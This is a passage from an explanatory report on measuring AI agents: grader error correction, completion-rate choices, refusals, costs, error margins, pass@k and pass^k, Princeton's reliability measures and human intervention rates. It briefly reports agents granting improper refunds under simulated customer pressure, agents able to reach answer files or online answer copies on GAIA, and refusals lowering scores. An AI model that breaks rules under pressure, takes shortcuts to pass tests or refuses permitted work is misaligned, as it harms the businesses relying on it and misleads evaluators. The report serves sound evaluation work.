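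When the researchers excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Transcript reviews have changed other results too. A scoring bug had led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks. Overly strict limits on numerical answers had lowered Claude Opus 4.5's result on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research, by 17%. In a cybersecurity evaluation, installing missing software raised performance by 10%.

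Transcripts also show differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the sound airline tasks, the simulated customer pressures the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

### Correcting a score for grader errors

Even a carefully audited grader will make some mistakes. If an evaluator knows how often, they can correct the score with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Let f be the share of bad outcomes that the grader passes and m the share of good outcomes that it fails. If T is the true success rate, then

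observed pass rate = T × (1 − m) + (1 − T) × f

and therefore

T = (observed pass rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose an agent passes 60% of its runs, and the grader passes 5% of bad outcomes and fails 10% of good ones. The true rate is (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 65%. In 1,000 runs, the expected numbers would be:

| | Graded as a pass | Graded as a fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 582 | 65 | 647 |
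| Bad outcome | 18 | 335 | 353 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The corrected success rate is only as reliable as the estimates of f and m. If the 5% came from two false passes among 40 bad outcomes, the real false-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, which puts the agent's true success rate anywhere from 66% down to 59%. The correction is especially unreliable when few runs pass. With the same error rates, it turns an observed 6% into about 1% and an observed 4% into a negative rate. A poor grader also makes the correction unreliable. If f and m are both 30%, the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by 2.5.

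Values of f and m measured on one agent also cannot safely be applied to another. An agent that finds a shortcut will have a much higher f than the agents used to measure it, and the Remote Labor Index's automated judge, which was calibrated on older models, overestimated newer ones. False fails vary between agents too. Repairing the τ-bench airline tasks raised GPT-5's score by 34 points and Qwen3's by nine, so no single correction would have been right for both.

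When people can review some of the new agent's own runs, the evaluator should instead use the method from the supplier reports and sample both passes and fails. Reviewers need to see the transcripts as well as the outcomes, because a copied ledger looks exactly like a correct one.

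## Completion rate: what counts and how sure the number is

Even with a faultless grader, two evaluators can report different completion rates from the same runs. The rate is the number of fully completed tasks divided by the number of tasks, and both numbers depend on the evaluator's choices. For the numerator, the evaluator must decide which requirements count. In *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), freelancers wrote rubrics for 322 Upwork jobs and labeled each item critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An agent completes a job only if it passes every critical and every important item, so it can miss all the optional ones and still complete the job.

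### Crashed and declined tasks

The evaluator must decide whether the denominator should include tasks that never got a fair attempt. Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks. It completes 62, gets 25 wrong and correctly declines eight, and the harness crashes on the other five.

| Tasks left out | Completion rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 of 100, or 62% | How much of the planned test ended in a completed task? |
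| Crashes | 62 of 95, or 65% | How much of the work does the agent get done when the test itself works? |
| Crashes and declined tasks | 62 of 87, or 71% | How often does the agent succeed at the tasks it attempts? |

A company deciding whether to use the agent needs the 65% rate. Someone else has to do the tasks the agent declines, whereas a fault in the evaluator's harness won't affect the company. The 71% rate is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the agent lacks ability or refuses too much. If the evaluator publishes all four counts, readers can calculate the rate they need.

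The 65% rests on the assumption that the five crashed tasks would have succeeded as often as the rest. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that 5.8% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0 crashed when Anthropic strictly enforced memory and processor limits, compared with 0.5% when it removed them, but most of the tasks that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Rerunning the five tasks in the example could bring the total to between 62 and 67, and Anthropic's result suggests it would be near the lower end.

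Sometimes the agent causes the crash. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on running computer infrastructure, reruns an unscored attempt only if the fault occurred before the agent started work. An agent that later damages its environment so badly that the grader can't run gets zero. Otherwise, an agent could get another attempt by breaking its environment. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) also reports coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. In its additional experiments, coverage was 2,062 of 2,073, or 99.5%, so the missing runs could hardly have changed the results.

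Refusals can change a score much more. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) reported tests in which two other Claude models took over when Fable refused. They assisted on 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. The score was 22.9% with their help and 10.7% if every assisted task counted as a failure. The lower score is equivalent to 28 passes, so Fable passed 42% of the 67 tasks it handled alone. A customer should expect a score of about 22.9% if their system has the same substitutes and about 10.7% if it doesn't.

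That 42% isn't comparable to another model's score on all 262 tasks, because models don't refuse at random. LatchBio, which tested Fable 5.1 on biology tasks, found that the model did not refuse genomic tasks that required no interpretation, such as counting differences from a reference sequence. Refusals also depended on the scaffold. On one benchmark, Fable refused 49.3% of the time in a scaffold called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code, so leaving out refusals would leave a different set of tasks for each scaffold.

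A fair comparison scores every agent on the same remaining tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that *Agents' Last Exam* did this for the earlier Claude Fable 5. On the tasks Fable answered without a substitute, it passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. On the full set, with Claude Opus 4.8 filling in for Fable where needed, the pass rates were 22.0% and 24.0%.

Benchmark maintainers change the denominator as well. Terminal-Bench dropped eight tasks for version 4.0, including two because of refusals and two because the latest models always solved them. Removing tasks that all agents solve lowers the agents' completion rates, even though they haven't become worse.

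### Full completion and partial credit

Suppose an agent meets 80% of the requirements on each of ten tasks. It scores 80% with partial credit, but its completion rate is 0% if a task must meet every requirement to count. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, passes a task at a coverage score of 0.75, and under a similar threshold the completion rate for these ten tasks would be 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra showed a similar gap between partial credit and completion on tasks from Epoch's own work, averaging 65% without completing any task to the required standard.

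Partial credit measures progress better than completion rate does while agents complete almost no tasks. If a task has ten requirements and success on each is independent of the others, raising an agent's success rate per requirement from 50% to 70% lifts its completion rate only from 0.1% to about 3%. The completion rate on a test of 100 tasks might easily fail to reveal that improvement, but the average partial score would show it.

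Scoring each requirement separately also helps developers find faults. Yi and colleagues grouped their rubric items by subject and compared each group's share of all items with its share of the failures. Items about the structure of financial reports and updates to their data made up 3.4% of all items but 7.5% of the failures, so developers could start there.

Partial credit can badly mislead a company that is deciding whether to hand work over to an agent. If each of the five checks in the invoice grader is worth 20%, an idle agent earns 40%, and one that handles the duplicate correctly but enters a fraudster's bank details earns 80%, even though the company would be better off with the idle one. Even if an employee will finish whatever the agent leaves undone, the employee can't tell from a score of 80% whether the rest will take five minutes or a day.

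### Giving some tasks more weight

A plain completion rate counts every test task equally, however often the task comes up in real work. Suppose the invoice company handles 1,000 documents a month, and the evaluator has measured the agent separately on three kinds of document.

| Kind of task | Completion rate | Tasks per month | Human hours per month | Euros at stake per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
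| Plain invoices | 90% | 900 | 75 | 450,000 |
| Duplicate invoices | 60% | 80 | 20 | 160,000 |
| Disputes with suppliers | 20% | 20 | 60 | 900,000 |
| **Overall rate with these weights** | 57% (each kind equal) | 86% | 59% | 45% |

The 86% is useful for predicting how many documents the agent will process correctly. The 59% is more useful for staffing, because the agent does worst on the work that takes people longest. The 45% is the share of the money in tasks the agent gets right. Yi and colleagues similarly weight by value, adding up what clients originally paid for the jobs an agent completes.

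Uneven weights make the result less certain. Disputes account for 60% of the money, so the 45% depends heavily on the agent's results on disputes, and testing only five of them would give a very imprecise estimate. An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by testing more disputes than their frequency alone would justify and then applying the weights.

### Budgets and the cost of a completed task

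An agent that completes 70% of tasks in an hour may complete more in a day, so a completion rate needs a stated limit on time, money and attempts. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in a simpler one called Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when runs were allowed up to 32 times as long, which suggests that Codex had scored higher mainly because it was faster.

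Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, which frontier models rarely use up. Longer limits aren't always more realistic, though. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a countdown link that can disappear before the agent clicks it. For work with real deadlines, the paper recommends plotting success against the time allowed. The number of attempts also matters, because an agent that can submit the best of three attempts has an easier test than one that gets a single try. Allowing three attempts is realistic only if someone at the company can tell which result is best.

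Money spent on failures belongs in the price of the successes:

cost per completed task = total cost of all runs / number of tasks completed

With one run per task, the cost per completed task is the cost per run divided by the completion rate. An invoice agent that costs 0.40 euros per run and completes 65% of its tasks costs about 0.62 euros per completed task. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies the same division to each problem separately and sets the cost to infinity when no attempt succeeds.

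A pooled figure can hide such impossible tasks. In one set-up tested in *AstronOS* (2026), a paper on software for running long agent tasks, 15 of 30 runs passed at an average of 59,268 tokens (pieces of text) per run, or about 118,500 per pass. The 30 runs were three attempts at each of ten tasks. Only five tasks had any passes, so all three attempts at each of those five must have succeeded. Using another 118,500 tokens on one of the failed tasks would probably not produce a pass.

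*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* advises evaluators to report costs in dollars, along with the prices they used, because tokens aren't comparable between models. The total should include the cost of tool calls, running the environment and checking results. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 used about twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost a ninth as much per run. They also calculated the cost per task solved in all three of its runs. In April 2026, this was $2.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.58 for GLM 5 Turbo, although Opus solved more of the tasks in all three runs (70.8% against 57.1%).

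The agent with the lowest cost per completed task may still be the wrong choice. Yi and colleagues calculate the expected net value of a run as s × V − c, where s is the success rate, V the value of a completed task and c the cost of a run. Suppose a second invoice agent costs 2.00 euros per run and completes 80% of tasks. Each completed task then costs 2.50 euros, four times as much as with the first agent. But over 100 runs the second agent completes 15 more tasks for an extra 160 euros, so it is the better choice whenever a completed task is worth more than about 10.70 euros. This calculation values a failure at zero, so the case for the more accurate agent is much stronger if some failures lead the company to pay a 1,840-euro invoice twice.

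### How large the margin of error is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics that many evaluators now use. He treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. With one pass-or-fail run on each of n independent tasks, and a completion rate of p, the standard error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. For 70% on 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.6 points and the margin is about ±9 points, so the agent's rate across the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. *MCP-Atlas* gives an example of 78.2% ± 2.5 points on 1,000 tasks, but each task took an average of 4.6 hours of expert work to produce, or about 4,600 hours in total.

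The formula blurs the distinction between an AI system's accuracy on the fixed set of test items and its accuracy on the wider range of similar items. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of its February 2026 report on benchmark statistics, separates the two. Miller's margin applies to the wider range. It is too large for the fixed set, where the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation between runs, which one run per task cannot measure. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

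NIST also shows that a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty can often narrow the margin of error, though it requires more assumptions. Methods like this can't correct for an unrepresentative sample, such as one limited to projects that experts were free to share.

**Small tests.** Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that specialised benchmarks are often too small for this. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. An agent that passes all 20 tasks gets a margin of zero, which implies that it could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian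 intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

**Tasks that share a source.** A hundred invoices from 20 suppliers provide less information than a hundred from different suppliers, because an agent that misreads one supplier's layout will probably misread it again. If each source supplies m tasks and the correlation between their results is r, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). With five invoices per supplier and a correlation of 0.5, ±9 points becomes about ±16. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Repeated runs of one task need the same adjustment because they are not new tasks.

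### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (June 2026) reports scores with margins of error for five models on its software benchmark. Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% ± 6.2, and Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 45.3% ± 6.3. The other three scored between 40.8% and 41.5%, with similar margins. Fable's lead is far too large to be sampling error, but the margins are too wide to establish the order of the other four.

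Results for each task can often settle a closer contest. Suppose agent A completes 70 of 100 tasks and agent B completes 62 of the same 100. If an evaluator treats the two scores as separate samples, the difference is 8 points ± 13, which could easily be chance. Now suppose both agents passed 60 tasks and both failed 28. A alone passed ten, and B alone passed two. The 88 tasks on which they agree don't help to separate them, and with paired results the standard error of the difference is

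√((share only A passed + share only B passed − difference²) / n)

That is √((0.10 + 0.02 − 0.08²) / 100), or 3.4 points, so the difference becomes 8 ± 6.6 and A is probably better. Miller recommends pairing wherever possible because agents tend to find the same tasks hard, so pairing improves precision without extra runs. Pairing requires results for each task. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance advises evaluators to consider publishing these alongside the totals, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

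Miller calculates that, under one plausible set of assumptions, even a paired test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and *Agents' Last Exam* v1.1 has 122.

### When no failures appear

Some failures are serious enough that a company wants them almost never to happen, such as paying a fraudster's account. Suppose the agent completes 300 independent runs without doing so. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives

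upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. A company that processes 1,000 documents a month therefore can't rule out nearly ten failures a month, even though it has never seen one. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

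The record covers only the agent that produced it, so a new model or scaffold needs a new set of runs. The runs must also be independent. If the 300 runs were ten attempts at each of 30 invoices, and whether the agent makes an error depends entirely on the invoice, the evaluator has only 30 independent observations and the upper bound on the error rate is about 10%.

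## Repeated runs: whether success can be relied on

Running an agent ten times on the same invoice shows whether an agent that succeeded once would succeed again, though it adds little to what an evaluator knows about other invoices. Evaluators summarise repeated runs with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Both equal the completion rate when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

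To estimate them, the evaluator runs a task n times, counts the c successes and considers every way of picking k runs out of the n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. Suppose an agent gets an invoice right in seven of ten runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. All three succeed in 35 of them, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. All three fail in one, so at least one succeeds in the other 119, and pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

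Some evaluators estimate pass^k by raising the observed success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.7³, or 34%. This overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Microsoft's ThinkingBox, uses this estimate anyway because the exact formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it barely separates weak models. The paper reports a pass^20 of 17.6% for the open-weight model Kimi-K3, although the model passed all 20 runs on only 13.4% of tasks.

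### Two agents that both complete 80%

Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Agent B always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 0.8⁵ = 33% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% | 80% |

An agent with a completion rate of 80% might have an 80% chance of success on every task, or it might always succeed on 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest. A test with one run per task cannot distinguish these two cases. Repeated runs can, using pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all five runs of a task, averaged over tasks. Pass^5 is about 33% in the first case and 80% in the second. For any other agent with the same completion rate, it falls between these values, depending on how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task.

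If every invoice were a one-off, both agents would leave the company with the same number of errors. The difference between them matters when the same kind of job recurs. Suppose each supplier sends twelve invoices a year in the same layout, and B's success depends only on the layout. B then gets all twelve right for 80% of suppliers, while A does so for 7%. The company can also learn which suppliers B cannot handle and give their invoices to an employee. A can fail on any invoice, so someone would have to check them all.

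A is the better agent when it is easy to recognise a correct result and to try again. A programmer with good tests can rerun A until the tests pass, and will nearly always have a working change within five attempts, while B keeps failing the same fifth of the tasks. But pass@k applies only if every run starts afresh, which isn't possible once an agent has changed a live ledger or sent an email.

Real agents fall between agents A and B. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024. Their best-known result, cited in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), is that GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single run but only 25% on all eight runs. The second figure would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had behaved like agent A, and 61% if it had behaved like agent B.

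ThinkingBox matches the invented pair more closely. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of its 507 tasks. Several of the models are newer than those in Microsoft's earlier results.

| Model | Average completion rate | Passed all 20 runs | Mixed results | Failed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
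| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same completion rate, but Astra passed all 20 runs on more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 476 tasks, compared with 360 for Astra. A company that wants to hand over a fixed set of routine jobs would prefer Astra. Kimi-K3 looks better to a developer who can check results automatically and retry, or who wants to train a model on successful runs.

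Large values of k also magnify the effect of faults the agent didn't cause. Li and colleagues count a run as failed if the connection to the model or the test software breaks down. If such faults spoiled 1% of runs, an agent that never made a mistake would have a pass^20 of 82%. The simulated customer can also make mistakes. In an audit of 19,390 of its replies, two model judges flagged 6.3% for stating or contradicting something without support, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked.

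### Why identical runs end differently

A model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model picks the word it calculates to be most likely, but its output can still vary between runs because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied about as much at temperature zero as at normal settings.

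In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, had to add a method to the web framework Django. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search", searched inside a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the transcript, so a small difference could affect nearly all of the task.

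### More runs or more tasks

Repeated runs make a completion rate more precise only when chance within each task causes much of the uncertainty. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error is

standard error = √((variance between tasks + variance within tasks / runs per task) / number of tasks)

The variance between tasks measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from one task to another. The variance within tasks is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success on a task.

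For agent A, all of the variance, 0.16, lies within tasks. One run on each of 100 tasks gives a 95% margin of about ±8 points, and five runs on each narrow it to ±3.5. For agent B, all of the variance lies between tasks, so the margin stays at ±8 points however often the evaluator repeats the tasks. If the evaluator spends the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks, the margin is ±3.5 points for both agents. For the same number of runs, new tasks therefore estimate the completion rate at least as precisely as repeats, but they take more work to write, and running each task only once doesn't measure pass^k.

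Agents that have been measured tend to be closer to B. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them for a Claude Sonnet agent on 87 tasks. By the formula, the margin is ±9.0 points with one run per task, and would be ±8.2 with five and ±7.9 with unlimited runs. A single run on twice as many tasks would narrow it more, to ±6.4. The repeated runs were still useful because they showed that the agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. A single run would have counted some unreliable successes as dependable.

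Repeated runs can also add little information about cost. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), each set-up had 712 runs, but repeats of the same task cost such similar amounts that the runs provided only as much information as about 38 to 45 independent ones.

More runs are the right choice when the evaluator cares about a fixed set of tasks, for example when testing whether a scaffold change helped on a particular benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with typical variation between runs, each agent would have to attempt all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified nine times to give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 times to give the same chance of detecting a one-point improvement.

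Five runs also give little evidence about any one task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task passes all five runs 59% of the time. *2d-fet-bench* (2026), a benchmark on transistor design, points out that tasks with five passes or five failures add nothing to the estimated variance, so an evaluator can be too confident about future runs.

### Princeton's twelve measures

Repeating a success is only one part of what engineers mean by reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) surveyed aviation, nuclear power, car safety and industrial process control, and found four concerns common to all these fields. They turned these concerns into twelve measures for agents, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

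| Dimension | Measure | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls vary little |
| Robustness | Faults | The agent still succeeds when tools fail |
| | Environment | It still succeeds when data formats and tool interfaces change |
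| | Prompt | It still succeeds when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the result on each task |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
| | Harm | The broken rules do little damage |

**Outcome consistency** is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs have the same outcome and 0 if they split evenly. Agent A scores 0.36 and agent B scores 1 when p is set to each task's true success rate. B scores 1 even though it never completes some tasks, because a task that always fails scores the same as one that always succeeds.

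With few runs, the measure gives scores that are too high on average. With five runs, chance agreement would raise A's expected score to about 0.49, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. In an early preprint of the paper, scores were too low because an error in the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. A task with four successes in five runs scored 0, while the final version gives it 0.36.

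**Robustness** compares completion rates with and without a disturbance:

robustness = completion rate under changed conditions / normal completion rate, up to a maximum of 1

An agent that drops from 70% to 63% scores 0.9.

**Calibration** starts by sorting tasks into groups by the confidence the agent states after finishing. Then

calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group × gap between average confidence and completion rate)

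Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on half its tasks and completes 60% of them, and reports 60% confidence on the other half and completes 50%. Its calibration score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.8. An agent that completes 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which results to check. Discrimination measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score, 1 minus the average squared gap between the confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

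**Safety** combines frequency and severity:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Each violation counts 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on its severity, and a task with several violations is scored on the worst one. An invoice agent that enters a fraudster's bank details on two tasks in 100 scores 0.98 for safety. An agent that commits a minor breach on eight tasks in 100 gets the same score, although a company would not consider them equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the simple average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

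### How they tested 15 models

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted the 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues had found to be sound. It ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

Rabanser and colleagues then changed the test conditions. They used GPT-4o to reword each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They interrupted 20% of tool calls with timeouts, server errors and similar failures. They also renamed data fields and altered date and number formats. To measure safety, they had GPT-4o check the transcripts for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without checking the customer's identity.

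They also repaired the GAIA set-up before the final version. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, agents could previously open a folder containing a file with the correct answer, see the benchmark's name in file paths, and find copies of the answers online.

### Completion rates rose faster than reliability

Over roughly two years of releases, completion rates climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but very little on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this may be because τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended questions allow more ways to fail. They add that other factors, such as the benchmarks' difficulty or the evaluation protocol, may also contribute.

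Some of the lag comes from how the score is calculated. On the dashboard, completion rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and no agent scored below 0.84 on it, which left little room to improve. Consistent failure also raises a weak agent's score. The least accurate of the 15 agents has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. The results for each dimension are therefore better evidence than the single trend line.

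Consistency improved little. Scores for consistency of outcome ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. Agents took similar kinds of action in each run but varied the order, which may not affect the outcome but makes their work harder to audit. Costs also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA's harder questions.

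**Predictability** improved in calibration, meaning that newer models' confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Claude models did best. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scores only 0.54 on discrimination, so its confidence barely separates the two. On τ-bench, most agents would have gained nothing by handing their least confident results to a person. Faulty answer keys can distort these measures too, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Calibration improved when the researchers left out the faulty τ-bench tasks.

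Safety also improved. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

The most surprising result was that agents coped well with technical faults, but many did worse when the request was reworded. All 15 agents scored lower on robustness to rewording than to faults, with averages of 0.86 and 0.97.

The comparison between technical faults and rewordings is uneven, because rewordings affect every run while few faults reach the agent. According to the paper's pseudocode, the fault injector retries an interrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before it returns an error to the agent. Only about 2% of calls therefore return an error, and in a run of ten calls the agent would usually receive none. Some rewordings also change the question slightly. In one of the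 paper's examples, "the most recent census data available" becomes "recent census data". The results show that many agents are sensitive to phrasing, but they cannot establish that agents handle technical faults better than rewording of equal severity.

### Objections and limits

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that greater capability will make it redundant, since an agent that completes every task is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100%, but point out that current agents are far from it and that agents with equal completion rates can fail in very different ways. In *New Paper*, their essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that reliability would stop mattering for high-stakes unattended work only at completion rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. The comparison of agents A and B supports their reply for recurring work, but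 for one-off tasks the two agents do equal damage unless somebody can tell in advance which tasks B will fail.

The essay also concedes that reliability may be improving slowly only by comparison. A straight line extended through the preprint's results would reach 100% within three years. The three authors doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

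Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can drop or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their work. That is sensible, but it means no single ranking by overall reliability is right for everyone. A company that runs an invoice agent unattended would care most about outcome consistency and safety, and might not mind what order the agent opens its files in.

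The evidence also covers only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and neither scaffold was Claude Code or Codex. Running agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they are at the settings people use. The safety scores depend on an older model's judgement and on a debatable scale, where violations that its instructions class as "high", such as exposing private data, can count as only 0.5. With only 26 τ-bench tasks, a 70% completion rate can have a margin of error of up to ±18 points, however many times the agents repeat them.

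As of late November 2026, the dashboard had no models newer than the paper's, so it doesn't cover the generation of GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The ThinkingBox results suggest that consistency may have improved since then. GPT-5.4 passed some runs and failed others on 66% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 71%, compared with only 32% for Claude Opus 5 and 25% for GPT-6 Astra. But much of Astra's consistency came from repeated failure, since it failed all 20 runs on more than three times as many tasks as GPT-5.4 did.

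## Intervention rate: how often a person has to step in

An agent that sometimes fails can still be useful if a person is there to step in, but each intervention takes some of that person's time. The intervention rate measures how often this happens, most simply as the share of tasks with at least one intervention. A person intervenes when they correct, redirect, unblock or take over from the agent after handing it the task.

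Intervention rate has no standard definition, and published figures differ in what they count and in the unit they count it over. In September 2026, OpenAI reported intervention figures for its own researchers without defining "intervention". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains three measures: interventions per session, interruptions per turn (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), and the share of tool calls with some human involvement. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also divides work into turns at each human input, but it measures supervision by session because its productivity data fit sessions better.

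### Which acts count

Suppose a clerk supervising the invoice agent clicks a button to approve its email to the supplier. An evaluator learns little about the agent from this approval, because the software's settings determine how often approval is required. Claude Code, for instance, requires approval for every action by default, so an evaluator who counted approvals as interventions would record one on almost every task. Evaluators should therefore count approvals separately, but count a refusal as a correction.

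If the agent asks whether two invoices cover the same delivery and the clerk answers, that is an intervention, but it may come from a gap in the request or the files rather than a weakness in the agent. If the clerk notices a second debt in the ledger and tells the agent to reverse it, the intervention is a correction. If the clerk gives up and makes the entry by hand, it is a takeover, and the agent hasn't completed the task even if the ledger is right.

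Who stopped the work also matters. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons behind 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code and 500,000 turns that ended without an interruption. When Claude stopped by itself, the most common reasons were to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%). In another 12% of cases, it needed a password or other access that a better model would also have lacked.

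People most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). But 7% of interruptions came from users who had enough help to continue alone, another 7% from users who wanted to do the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. So at least 19% of interruptions had no obvious connection to a mistake by the agent.

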